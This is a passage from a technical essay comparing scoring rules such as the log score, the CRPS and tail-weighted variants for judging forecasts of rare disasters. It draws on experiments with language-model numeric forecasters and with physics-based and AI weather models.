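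In their example the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error would reward 4 the most and 8 the least. The CRPS of the set is 0.89. Removing 8 raises it to 1.25, while removing 3 raises it only to 1.00. So 8 gets more credit than 3, despite being further from the truth, because it is the only answer above the true value.

Park and colleagues tested the method on the running time and memory use of programs and on three properties of molecules. They compared it with squared-error rewards and with ordinary fine-tuning, which maximizes the likelihood of the correct digits and so amounts to training on the log score. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time missed that target by an average of 3 percentage points after CRPS training, 15 after fine-tuning and 42 after squared-error training. CRPS training also produced running-time forecasts that ranked programs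 better, with a correlation of 0.66 against 0.61 for fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that squared error destroys useful variation between answers. It is weaker evidence that the CRPS is better than the log score, because the two methods also differed in how they were trained. One learned from its own sampled answers and the other from the correct digits. In a side experiment, Park and colleagues had the model output a bell curve and changed only the loss. The log score and the CRPS then performed almost equally well, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.58 on running times and errors of 0.910 and 0.907 on a molecular property.

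The method also favors forecasts that are too narrow, which understate the probability of extreme outcomes. Its credit for spread averages the distances over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself, at a distance of zero. With twelve answers, this shrinks the credit by a twelfth. If the truth is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the model can change only the width of its forecast, it scores best with a standard deviation of about 0.85. It then gives outcomes above 3 a probability of about 0.02%, when the correct figure is 0.13%. Leaving out the self-pairings removes the bias. Park and colleagues rescaled every method's spread before measuring the intervals, so their results don't show whether the raw forecasts were too narrow.

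Twelve answers are also very few for learning about rare outcomes. If a model correctly gives a disaster a 1% chance, the disaster will appear in only about one in nine sets of twelve answers.

### Likelihood against the CRPS, digit by digit

*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* has the cleanest comparison of the log score and the CRPS. It computes both from the probabilities that a model gives to each digit, without sampling answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 artificial examples whose true distribution had two peaks. A third loss replaced the Brier score with the log score at every threshold of the CRPS.

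| Trained on | Test CRPS | Expected excess CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the digits | 0.2165 | 0.0034 | 7.84 |
| CRPS | 0.2197 | 0.0058 | 8.16 |
| Log score at each threshold | 0.2219 | 0.0069 | 8.18 |

Training on likelihood gave a better CRPS than training on the CRPS itself. The scores in the first column differ by only 1.5%, but most of each score is unavoidable. The researchers knew the true distribution, so they could estimate the avoidable part, which was 70% larger after CRPS training.

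Likelihood training probably did better because it got more information from each example. It used all four digits of every answer, while CRPS training checked only two randomly chosen thresholds out of 9,999, which makes each step much noisier. The likelihood runs reached their best results after about 800 updates, and the CRPS runs needed about 2,000 of the 2,250 allowed. CRPS training might catch up if it used more thresholds per example. The result is still useful to a developer whose final score is the CRPS, because it shows that training on a score isn't always the best way to improve it.

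All the outcomes lay between −2 and 2, so the experiment has no bearing on heavy tails, where the two rules differ most.

Another experiment in the same paper does show that the choice of units can change which method scores better. Models forecast the running times of programs after training on data in which some runs had hit a time limit. One method replaced each of these unfinished runs with a single number. Another used a mixture of five bell curves on a logarithmic scale. In milliseconds, the first method had the better CRPS, 0.0102 against 0.0114. When the same forecasts were scored on the logarithmic scale, the second was clearly better, 0.097 against 0.121.

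### Testing rare risks directly

None of these experiments was designed to measure the probabilities that a model gives to rare disasters. Some of the findings should still apply, because they concern the training method and not the subject of the questions. Dividing rewards by their spread distorts probabilities, a small set of answers rarely contains the tail, and a score computed from a few random thresholds gives a noisy training signal. The experiments do not show whether the log score or one of its rivals is better for rare events. On ordinary questions the differences were small and changed direction between studies, but for rare events the theory predicts large differences that none of these tests could have detected.

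A direct test is feasible using simulations with known probabilities, like the coin tosses described at the start. The test could include many risks of 1% and 0.1% among the ordinary questions, and the experimenter could compare the model's forecasts with the true probabilities instead of waiting for disasters. With real outcomes, telling a correct forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% under the log score would take roughly 1,070 questions, more than Turtel and colleagues had in their test set. Training would also need many questions about rare events, since a run as long as theirs would include only about 64 events even if every question concerned a 1% risk.

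## Scores aimed at the tail, and what no score can establish

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened rewards whoever always predicts disaster. The practice is tempting because ordinary questions reveal so little about rare risks, and newspapers follow it after crashes and earthquakes. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people, though they were later acquitted.

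In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 chemical plants have accidents. A careful forecaster gives every plant its correct 1% chance, and an alarmist gives every plant 90%. On the ten plants with accidents, the careful forecaster has a log score of 4.61 and the alarmist 0.11. Over all 1,000 plants, the careful forecaster averages 0.056 and the alarmist 2.28.

The log score is still proper, but it now evaluates forecasts only on the selected outcomes. These follow the distribution of outcomes given that a disaster happened, so the best report is that conditional distribution, which gives disaster a probability of 100%. The best report also differs from the true distribution when an evaluator keeps all the outcomes but multiplies each score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. It is then proportional to w(y)g(y), where g(y) is the true density.

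Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and some noise, with the noise contributing two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecaster knows the signal. Another forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The extremist knows the signal but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | Log score, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% only | Log score, highest 5% only |
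|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the highest 5%. This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the signal accounted for most of the variance, the perfect forecaster came first even on the extremes, because it had predicted most of them. Catastrophes are probably much closer to the noisy case, where the reversal occurs.

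An evaluator can safely select questions by anything known before the outcome, including the forecasts themselves. For example, they can look at all the questions about chemical plants, or all those where an AI system gave a probability above 10%. Testing AI systems on famous past disasters isn't safe, even if the systems know nothing about what happened, because whoever wrote the test chose the questions by their outcomes.

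### Two proper scores for the tail

A proper score that concentrates on extremes has to use every case, including those where nothing extreme happened. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by integrating only over values above a threshold t:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx, over x above t

If the outcome y is below the threshold t, the score is the integral of (1 − F(x))² above t, which penalizes the forecast for all the probability it put there. If y is above t, the score is the integral of F(x)² from t to y plus the integral of (1 − F(x))² beyond y. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023), a guide to software for such scores, describes an equivalent calculation that is convenient for forecasts given as samples. With a threshold of 1 million deaths, the evaluator replaces any sample or outcome below 1 million with 1 million, then computes the ordinary CRPS.

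The censored likelihood score, which Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed in 2011, is the corresponding log score:

- if y is at or below t: −ln F(t)
- if y is above t: −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density

All outcomes below the threshold t count as a single event. For an outcome y above it, the score is the sum of two parts, −ln(1 − F(t)) for the chance of passing the threshold and −ln(f(y)/(1 − F(t))) for where above the threshold the outcome fell. Diks and colleagues also proposed a conditional likelihood score, which keeps only the second part. It is proper, but it gives the same score to a forecaster who puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and one who puts it at one in a trillion, if they agree on how bad a disaster would be.

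In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, both tail scores restore the right order. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the one with the long-run distribution and 0.575 for the extremist. The censored likelihood scores are 0.164, 0.204 and 2.205.

The pandemic tail from earlier shows how the two differ. The true chance of more than x deaths was 0.01 × (x / 1 million)^(−1.5) for any x above 1 million. We can compare the correct forecast with two wrong ones. The "low" forecast makes every probability in the tail ten times too small. The "thin" forecast has the correct 1% chance of passing 1 million deaths, but its exponent is −3 instead of −1.5, so it gives the largest pandemics far too little probability. The threshold is 1 million deaths, and densities are per million deaths.

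| Forecast | Threshold-weighted CRPS, toll below 1 million | Same, toll of 30 million | Censored likelihood score, toll below 1 million | Same, toll of 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 deaths | 28.967 million | 0.0101 | 12.70 |
| Low | 0.5 deaths | 28.997 million | 0.0010 | 15.01 |
| Thin | 20 deaths | 28.990 million | 0.0101 | 17.11 |

Under both scores, the low forecast does better than the correct one when the toll stays below 1 million and worse when a large pandemic occurs.

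After a toll of 30 million, the two scores rank the wrong forecasts differently. The censored likelihood score is local above the threshold, so it depends only on the density at 30 million. It ranks the low forecast higher because that forecast's density there is about eight times the thin one's. The threshold-weighted CRPS compares the forecasts at every toll above 1 million. It ranks the thin forecast higher because that forecast gave a higher chance of exceeding any toll up to about 4.6 million, which outweighs its lower chances at higher tolls.

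Each score keeps the weakness of the rule it came from. The censored likelihood score is the same whether the rest of the tail probability was near 25 million deaths or barely above 1 million. Very small probabilities have little effect on the threshold-weighted CRPS, even in the region it is designed to assess, so the correct and low forecasts score almost the same after a toll of 30 million.

Both scores also ignore how a forecast spreads its probability below the threshold, so they give no credit for warning of a lesser disaster. Under the RPS, that credit let a forecast with a 0% chance of catastrophe win. With ordered bins and a threshold at the top boundary, the only part of the RPS that remains is the Brier score for the catastrophe. An evaluator who thinks warnings of 900,000 deaths have some value can use a weight that rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. Lerch and colleagues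 tried a weight shaped like a normal cumulative distribution, and the perfect forecaster again came first.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

The choice of threshold can determine which of two wrong forecasts scores better. The table gives the expected excess loss of the low and thin forecasts at two thresholds.

| Score | Forecast | Threshold of 1 million | Threshold of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
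| Threshold-weighted CRPS, in deaths | Low | 40 | 0.41 |
| | Thin | 13 | 0.48 |
| Censored likelihood score | Low | 0.0141 | 0.00044 |
| | Thin | 0.0031 | 0.00088 |

Under both scores, the thin forecast does better with a threshold of 1 million, and the low forecast does better with a threshold of 10 million. Both thresholds are valid, since the thin forecast is more accurate about moderately large pandemics and less accurate about enormous ones. But an AI company that could pick the threshold after seeing the results could make either model look better.

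*Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar reversal in a simulation with two imperfect forecasters. One used only the long-run distribution, and the other knew the current conditions but made every forecast 50% too large. The first forecaster could outscore the second by reporting only results for thresholds above the 96th percentile.

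Choosing the threshold after seeing the outcomes is worse still. An evaluator who sets it just below the toll of each disaster is again judging forecasts only on the disasters. One who sets it above the largest recorded toll guarantees that the forecast with less probability above the threshold gets the better score. The people who will use the forecasts should therefore choose the threshold before they see either the forecasts or the outcomes.

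### When few outcomes pass the threshold

Even a threshold fixed in advance may exceed every outcome in the record. The scores then depend only on the forecasts, and the forecast with the lighter tail scores better whatever the truth is. Lerch and colleagues studied how often this misleads a standard test for a difference in average scores. They drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared two wrong forecasts, a normal distribution and an equal mixture of the normal with the truth. The mixture has the better expected score under every proper rule. As the threshold rose, tests based on the two tail scores picked the mixture less often, and eventually almost never. They also wrongly picked the normal more often.

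They also ran the reverse experiment, in which the outcomes followed a normal distribution and the two forecasts compared were the mixture and the heavy-tailed distribution. A higher threshold seemed to help the tail scores identify the better forecast. Lerch and colleagues suspect that the same bias produced this result, because the better forecast happened to have the lighter tail.

Another experiment compared a correct normal forecast with a heavier-tailed one of the same variance. At extreme thresholds, the ordinary log score identified the correct forecast much more often than the tail scores did. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains this result, as it did Wheatcroft's football results. Tail scores discard detail below the threshold that helps show which forecast is right. The lemma doesn't apply when both forecasts are wrong, and in the experiment with the heavy-tailed truth, the ordinary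 CRPS did better than the ordinary log score.

Allen defends weighted scores on the grounds that when they do find a difference, it is easier to interpret. A better ordinary log score may come entirely from mild years, whereas a better censored likelihood score has to come from the tail or from the chance of reaching it. I think this is the right reason to use weighted scores. They focus the evaluation on the intended question, but they can't make up for having seen too few disasters.

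### The limit on every proper score

More data would help with all of these problems, but Taillardat and colleagues identified another that more data can't fully solve. For any true distribution and any margin, however small, some forecast has a different kind of tail but an expected CRPS within that margin of the best possible. This holds however the evaluator weights the tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to every proper score with finite expected values.

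Let G be the true distribution, H a distribution with a much heavier tail, and the forecast F a mixture that puts a weight of one in a million on H and the rest on G. Far enough into the tail, H dominates the mixture however small its weight, so F has the same tail exponent as H.

Under the log score, this error costs almost nothing. The density of F is at least 0.999999 times the density of G everywhere, so the score can't worsen by more than −ln 0.999999, or about 0.000001, whatever the outcome. Under the CRPS, the expected excess loss is the integral of the squared difference between F and G. That difference is a millionth of the difference between H and G, so its square is a trillionth as large:

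expected excess CRPS = 10⁻¹² × ∫ (H(x) − G(x))² dx

A weight on the tail changes the integral but not the trillionth.

Brehmer and Strokorb's general argument uses only propriety. Write λ for the share of H in the mixture, and S(P, Q), as before, for the expected loss of forecast P when outcomes follow Q. If outcomes really followed the mixture F, then forecasting F would do at least as well as forecasting G. A share λ of those outcomes would come from H, and on them F's advantage over G can't be larger than the advantage H itself would have. So on the remaining outcomes, which come from G, F can't lose by more than this advantage makes up for:

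S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × (S(G, H) − S(H, H))

The bracket doesn't depend on λ, so if it is finite, a small enough λ makes the excess loss as small as one likes. (For the log score the bracket can be infinite, for example if G is normal and H has a power-law tail, but the direct argument above still works.)

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores at once, so that at least one might catch each wrong tail, doesn't help. Suppose that for every forecast with a heavier tail than the truth, some score in the collection gave an excess loss of at least 0.01. The mixture always has a heavier tail, so by the inequality the bracket would have to be at least 0.01 × (1 − λ)/λ for some score. This bound grows without limit as λ shrinks. The collection's largest penalty for forecasting G when the truth is H would therefore have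 to be infinite for every H with a heavier tail than G. Such a collection could show whether a tail was right or wrong, but it would be useless for ranking two forecasts that were both wrong.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about the limiting tail, the behaviour of the distribution as outcomes grow without bound, so it doesn't rule out using scores to compare forecasts of large but finite disasters. Suppose the tolls of large pandemics follow a pure power law above 1 million deaths with an exponent of 3, and a mixture adds one part in a million of a power law with an exponent of 1.5. The heavier part doesn't contribute as much as the rest until 10 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive. It changes the chance of more than 100 million deaths by only 0.1%. A forecaster who mistook one distribution for the other would have the wrong limiting exponent but nearly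 the right probabilities for tolls that could occur.

Under the theorem, some forecasts with the wrong tail score nearly as well as the truth, but others can still be told apart from it. The thin forecast above had an expected excess censored likelihood score of 0.0031, so a long enough record would distinguish it from the truth. Brehmer and Strokorb note that in practice people usually want a high quantile or an average loss in the tail, which are better behaved than the exponent.

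For catastrophes, though, a remote part of the distribution can matter a great deal. If the one part in a million is human extinction instead of a heavier power law, it adds about 8,000 to the expected number of deaths per pandemic, but it still changes the expected log score by at most 0.000001 when the risk isn't real. No other way of judging the forecasts from outcomes would do better, because among 1,000 outcomes from the mixture, there is only a 0.1% chance that even one comes from the extra part. Otherwise, the record is exactly what the distribution without the extra part would have produced. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI system is right to put the risk of extinction at one in a million has to examine the system's reasons.

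### Tail calibration

Since scores can't show that a forecast's tail is correct, Allen, Koh and colleagues suggest checking directly whether forecasts of extremes match what happens. They call this tail calibration, and it has two parts.

1. Choose a high threshold t. Add up the probabilities that the forecasts gave to exceeding it, and divide the number of outcomes that did exceed it by this sum. The result is the occurrence ratio, which should be close to 1. A higher ratio means that the forecasts understated the risk.
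2. For each outcome y above the threshold, compute z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)). This is the probability, according to the forecast, that an outcome above t would be no larger than y. If the forecasts were right about severity, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that disasters were worse than the forecasts allowed for.
3. Repeat both steps with higher thresholds. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the agreement becomes exact as the threshold approaches the largest possible outcome.

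Suppose 1,000 forecasts are made, each for a separate outbreak with the pandemic tail above, and ten of the outbreaks kill more than 1 million people. The low forecast gave each outbreak a 0.1% chance of doing so, so its probabilities add up to 1 and its occurrence ratio is 10. Its values of z are spread evenly because it has the right exponent. The thin forecast has an occurrence ratio of 1, but on average about 32% of its values of z would be above 0.9, instead of 10%. At a threshold of 10 million deaths, its expected occurrence ratio is about 32 instead of 1.

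This diagnosis is more useful to a developer than a single score because it shows what to fix. The developer would raise the probability of a large pandemic in the low forecast and shift the thin one toward more severe pandemics.

Allen and colleagues prove that a correct occurrence ratio at ever higher thresholds is enough if a forecaster gives the same distribution every time. When forecasts vary from case to case, the severity check is also essential. In one of their examples, cases differ in how dangerous they are, and the forecaster assigns the right mix of danger levels, but at random. The forecasts give the right total number of large disasters. But these disasters happen mostly in the truly dangerous cases, where the assigned level is usually too low, so nearly all of them are much worse than forecast. At high enough thresholds, almost every value of z is close to 1.

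Ordinary calibration doesn't show that a forecast's tail is right. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster chooses at random between two forecasts, "evenly between −1 and 1" and "evenly between 0 and 2". The forecaster passes the usual calibration test, because the errors cancel and outcomes land in every tenth of the forecast distributions equally often. But the forecasts give an outcome above 0.99 an average probability of 25.5%, when the true probability is 1%. Allen and colleagues found a similar problem in European rainfall forecasts, where a method that looked reliable overall had tails that were much too light.

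A forecaster can pass the tail calibration check without being informative. Someone who reports the long-run distribution of death tolls for every outbreak passes, but can't tell a dangerous virus from a harmless one. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the check within groups defined by information that was available in advance, and this forecaster fails that version. For an AI system, the groups might be pandemics, wars and industrial accidents, or outbreaks with and without confirmed human-to-human spread. Even then, the check doesn't rank two forecasters who both fail it, but a proper score can.

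The number of disasters limits this method as much as any other. With ten expected exceedances, a correct forecaster's occurrence ratio falls between 0.4 and 1.7 about 97% of the time. That range is narrow enough to expose the low forecast, whose ratio was 10, but too wide to detect a forecaster who understates the risk by a third. Errors in severity are harder to detect. The thin forecast would typically have three of its ten values of z above 0.9, but a correct forecast also has at least three there 7% of the time. Dividing the questions into groups leaves even fewer disasters in each group.

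### Scoring the largest outcomes

A method from 2026 goes back to scores but changes what they are applied to. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, take the k largest outcomes in a record and divide each by the next largest one after them, so that the threshold comes from the data. If the distribution has a power-law tail and the threshold is high, these ratios approximately follow a pure power law that starts at 1. Each forecaster supplies a tail exponent a, and the log score of a ratio r is

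−ln a + (a + 1) ln r

The forecaster with the lowest average score over the k ratios wins. The best possible exponent is 1 divided by the average of ln r. This is the Hill estimator, a standard way to measure heavy tails. The CRPS also works, but only if the exponents are above 1, so that the means are finite.

This method avoids the forecaster's dilemma even though it scores forecasts only on the largest outcomes. The forecast it scores is already conditional on passing the threshold, so predicting disaster everywhere gains nothing. But the method doesn't measure how likely a disaster is. The alarmist who gives every outbreak a 90% chance of passing 1 million deaths gets a perfect result if the exponent is right. Evaluators would need to separately check the occurrence ratio or score the chance of passing the threshold.

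Bladt and Øhlenschlæger prove that the average score converges to the correct value as the record grows, provided that k also grows but shrinks as a share of the record. The threshold must therefore rise as data accumulates, so it can't stay fixed at 1 million deaths. The proof assumes that all outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution.

Their simulations show how much data the method needs. The true exponent was 1, and the competing exponents were 1.25, 0.83 and 0.67. They used two families of heavy-tailed distributions, Fréchet and Burr, and ran 100 simulations for each sample size. With 1,000 outcomes, the method didn't reliably pick the right exponent for either family at any k they tried. With 100,000 outcomes, it picked the right one in every Fréchet simulation at every k they tried. For the Burr distribution, whose tail approaches a power law more slowly, it did so consistently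 only when k was a small share of the sample. Letting the scale of the outcomes vary by up to a factor of two didn't change these conclusions.

They then applied the method to 1,340 injury claims from US car accidents, using exponents of 3.3, 2, 1.25, 1 and 0.77. The exponents 1.25 and 1 tied for first, followed by 0.77, 2 and 3.3. Among claims without a lawyer, an exponent of 2 did best, which suggests that these claims have a lighter tail.

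The tie matters because a power law with an exponent of 1.25 has a finite mean and one with an exponent of 1 doesn't, so more than a thousand claims weren't enough to settle whether the average claim is finite. If the true exponent is 1, a forecast that uses 1.25 has an expected log score only 0.027 worse per ratio than one that uses 1, and it takes about 350 ratios for the difference to reach two standard errors. Cirillo and Taleb's whole record of epidemics has only 72 entries.

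The method doesn't overturn Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem, because it scores the limiting exponent instead of the forecaster's full distribution. This can be unfair. The forecaster who adds one part in a million of a heavier power law to the true distribution is scored as if the whole forecast had the heavier law's exponent of 1.5 instead of the correct 3. The expected score is worse by 0.19 per ratio, even though the forecast's probability of exceeding any toll up to 1 billion deaths is within about 3% of the truth.

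Bladt and Øhlenschlæger also allow evaluators to score each forecast's own distribution above the threshold, which treats this forecaster fairly. The expected difference in score from the correct forecast then almost disappears at any threshold that a real record could reach. This is the better choice for death tolls, which can't exceed the number of people alive. People have to prepare for the chance of a disaster larger than any in the record, rather than for the exponent that is useful for calculating it.

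## Evidence from weather forecasting

A weather forecast usually starts as an ensemble, a set of simulations that begin from slightly different estimates of the current weather. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) puts the typical size at 5 to 50 simulations and notes that such a set has no probability density. To use the log score, forecasters must smooth the simulated values into a density, and the score of an extreme outcome then depends heavily on how they smoothed.

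The CRPS of an ensemble forecast depends only on the distances between members and the distance from each member to the outcome. By 2015, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was using it for the headline scores of its ensemble forecasts of temperature and rain. It has since become a common way to train AI weather models, according to *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026).

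With small ensembles, the ordinary CRPS favours forecasts that are too narrow, as it did with Park and colleagues' sets of twelve answers. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by not pairing members with themselves when it measures spread, but Lang and colleagues describe a case where it fails. If every member but one matches the outcome exactly, the last member can take any value without changing the score, because it adds as much to the credit for spread as to the error. They therefore train on a blend of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. They also trained versions of their model on two scores that compare whole maps or neighbourhoods instead of single points, and the forecasts were about equally good. All three scores are based on distance, so the experiment provides no evidence about likelihood training.

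### Fitting one curve with two scores

Ensembles are usually too narrow, so outcomes fall outside their range too often. Gneiting and colleagues corrected this by replacing each ensemble with a normal distribution. The distribution's mean is a weighted sum of the members plus a constant, and its variance is c + dS², where S² is the variance of the ensemble. They chose the weights and the constants c and d in two ways, by maximum likelihood and by minimising the CRPS, using the latest 40 days of data each time. The test covered two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest on 39 days in spring 2000. The intervals in the table should contain the outcome 66.7% of the time.

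| Quantity | Fitted by | Outcomes inside the interval | Average width | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure (millibars) | Likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 | 1.394 | 2.327 |
| | CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.393 | 2.326 |
| Temperature (degrees) | Likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 | 1.615 | 2.490 |
| | CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.606 | 2.487 |

Likelihood fitting made the intervals 4% wider for pressure and 9% wider for temperature than CRPS fitting did. The CRPS fit was slightly better on new data, even under the log score. Gneiting and colleagues preferred the CRPS because the log score is very sensitive to outliers, and many meteorologists followed them. But the intervals cover only the middle two thirds of the distribution, and a forecast that is accurate in that range can still be wrong about extremes.

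Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018), in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, examined the whole distribution, using about 581,000 temperature forecasts for 11 places in central Europe. In their example of one-day forecasts for an Alpine site, the normal curve fitted by likelihood was too wide, so too many outcomes landed near its centre. The curve fitted by CRPS was better in the centre, but too many outcomes landed in its extreme tails. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier example with 99% calm and 1% wild outcomes.

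Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t, a similar curve whose tails follow a power law with an adjustable exponent, nearly removed the trade-off. Fitting by likelihood and fitting by CRPS then gave almost the same forecasts, and both sets were better than before. Across 311 combinations of place and forecast period, the t distribution beat the normal under the log score in 97% of cases when fitted by likelihood and 93% when fitted by CRPS. The median tail exponent was about 9 with likelihood and 11 with CRPS, so fitting by CRPS still produced slightly lighter tails.

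In a simulation with a known distribution, both methods recovered it if they used the right family of curves, and likelihood was slightly more precise. Gebetsberger and colleagues therefore recommend neither method over the other. A gap between the two fits suggests that the curve has the wrong shape. Developers can easily test for this by switching from one score to the other. If the model's forecasts change noticeably, they should first look for a better model of the tail.

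### Strong winds in the UK

A more flexible model doesn't guarantee a better tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations. They trained on 21 months of data and tested on the next 15, with three kinds of model:

- a normal distribution cut off at zero, with a centre and spread that depend on the Met Office ensemble through a simple linear formula
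- a neural network that outputs the centre and spread of the same kind of curve
- a generative neural network that outputs 250 possible wind speeds and assumes no particular curve

They trained all three models on the CRPS and checked their tail calibration (whether extremes were as frequent and as severe as forecast) above 12.5 metres per second, a speed that about one observation in forty exceeds. The linear model was well calibrated overall, but its tail was too light.

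They trained each neural network 100 times from different random starting points. The runs had almost identical CRPS values and overall calibration, but their tails differed widely. Some runs of the first network were reasonably well calibrated in the tail and others were far off, while all 100 runs of the generative network failed. A developer who trains several networks and keeps the one with the best CRPS is therefore choosing its tail calibration more or less at random.

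Wessel and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds five times the threshold-weighted CRPS to the ordinary CRPS, so that every wind speed above 12.5 counts six times as much as those below. The second adds a penalty for poor tail calibration. To compute it, take the values of z from the tail calibration check for the n outcomes above the threshold, and sort them from smallest to largest. With R as the occurrence ratio (observed extremes divided by forecast ones), the penalty is

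average of |R × z(i) − i/n|, over i from 1 to n

The penalty is close to zero if the forecast gets both the frequency and the severity of extremes right. It is larger for underestimating risk than for overestimating it by the same factor. If severity is right but the forecast makes extremes ten times too rare, R is 10 and the penalty is about 4.5. If the forecast makes them ten times too common, R is 0.1 and the penalty is about 0.45.

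The table shows how much each remedy improved the forecasts on the test data, compared with training on the CRPS alone. Negative numbers mean the forecasts got worse. The figures for the networks are averages over 100 runs.

| Model | Added to the CRPS | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
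| Network with a fixed curve | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Generative network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |
| | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |

The threshold-weighted CRPS roughly halved every model's tail error and barely worsened forecasts of ordinary winds. The tail penalty reduced tail error further for two of the models but did more harm to forecasts of ordinary winds. The 187% increase in the linear model's overall calibration error makes the harm look greater than it was, because that error was small to begin with. In absolute terms, the tail improved by more than the rest deteriorated. The 2% is an average over networks that had very different tail errors before the penalty was applied. The penalty helped those with large tail errors and slightly harmed some whose tail errors were already small.

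Training on the threshold-weighted CRPS improved that score by only 0.1% to 0.4%. An evaluator who compared the models on this score would hardly have noticed that the tail error had halved, even though the score is designed for extremes. The tail penalty made the score slightly worse.

The study doesn't show that likelihood training would have avoided the problem. In a simulated example, Wessel and colleagues used the log score to find the best mixture of two forecasts, one calibrated overall but not in the tail, and the other calibrated in the tail but not overall. With 100,000 outcomes, the log score gave the first forecast a weight of 72%, and the mixture was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. Adding the censored likelihood score increased the second forecast's weight.

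### Do AI models have a ceiling?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics simulation. It covers heat, cold and wind beyond anything recorded at the same place in the same month between 1979 and 2017. The data for 2020 alone contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, according to Physics World. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their size, and their errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models are limited, "as if they had an implicit ceiling", to extremes they have already seen.

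The three AI models each produce a single number, and their developers trained them to minimise squared or absolute error, which favours forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose the correct forecast for tomorrow is a normal distribution centred on 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the average is 38°C, although there is a 16% chance of a new record. On days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41°C, so the forecast is about 3 degrees too low on average. On days that break it by more than 2 degrees, the average shortfall is 4.7 degrees. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecaster knows the exact distribution.

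HRES is a single simulation of one possible future, so it sometimes forecasts values above the record and sometimes values well below it. Comparing HRES with the AI models only on days with records therefore favours HRES, another case of the forecaster's dilemma. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) confirms this, finding that HRES forecasts records much more often than the AI models and usually scores better when the evaluation covers only extremes that happened. The AI models usually score better when false alarms are penalised more than misses.

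To compare models fairly, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each model's single-number forecasts into distributions by the same statistical method, then scores the distributions. It finds that GraphCast and FuXi are more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. Because the conversion uses the same outcomes as the test, the result measures how much information the forecasts contain, not how well anyone could have used it at the time.

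### The heat records of 2022

Newer AI models produce ensembles, which allow a direct test. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Google DeepMind trained one of them, WeatherNext 2, on the CRPS. The other, WeatherGen, uses diffusion, which learns to turn random noise into realistic weather maps. The comparison also included the physics ensemble after a statistical correction like the one from 2005.

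The first two results columns cover forecasts of records made three days ahead, and the last covers forecasts made from half a day to five days ahead.

| Forecast | Occurrence ratio | Improvement in Brier score | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 1.48 | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 0.72 | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | about 0.95 | 21% | 11–21% |
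| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 24% | 9–17% |

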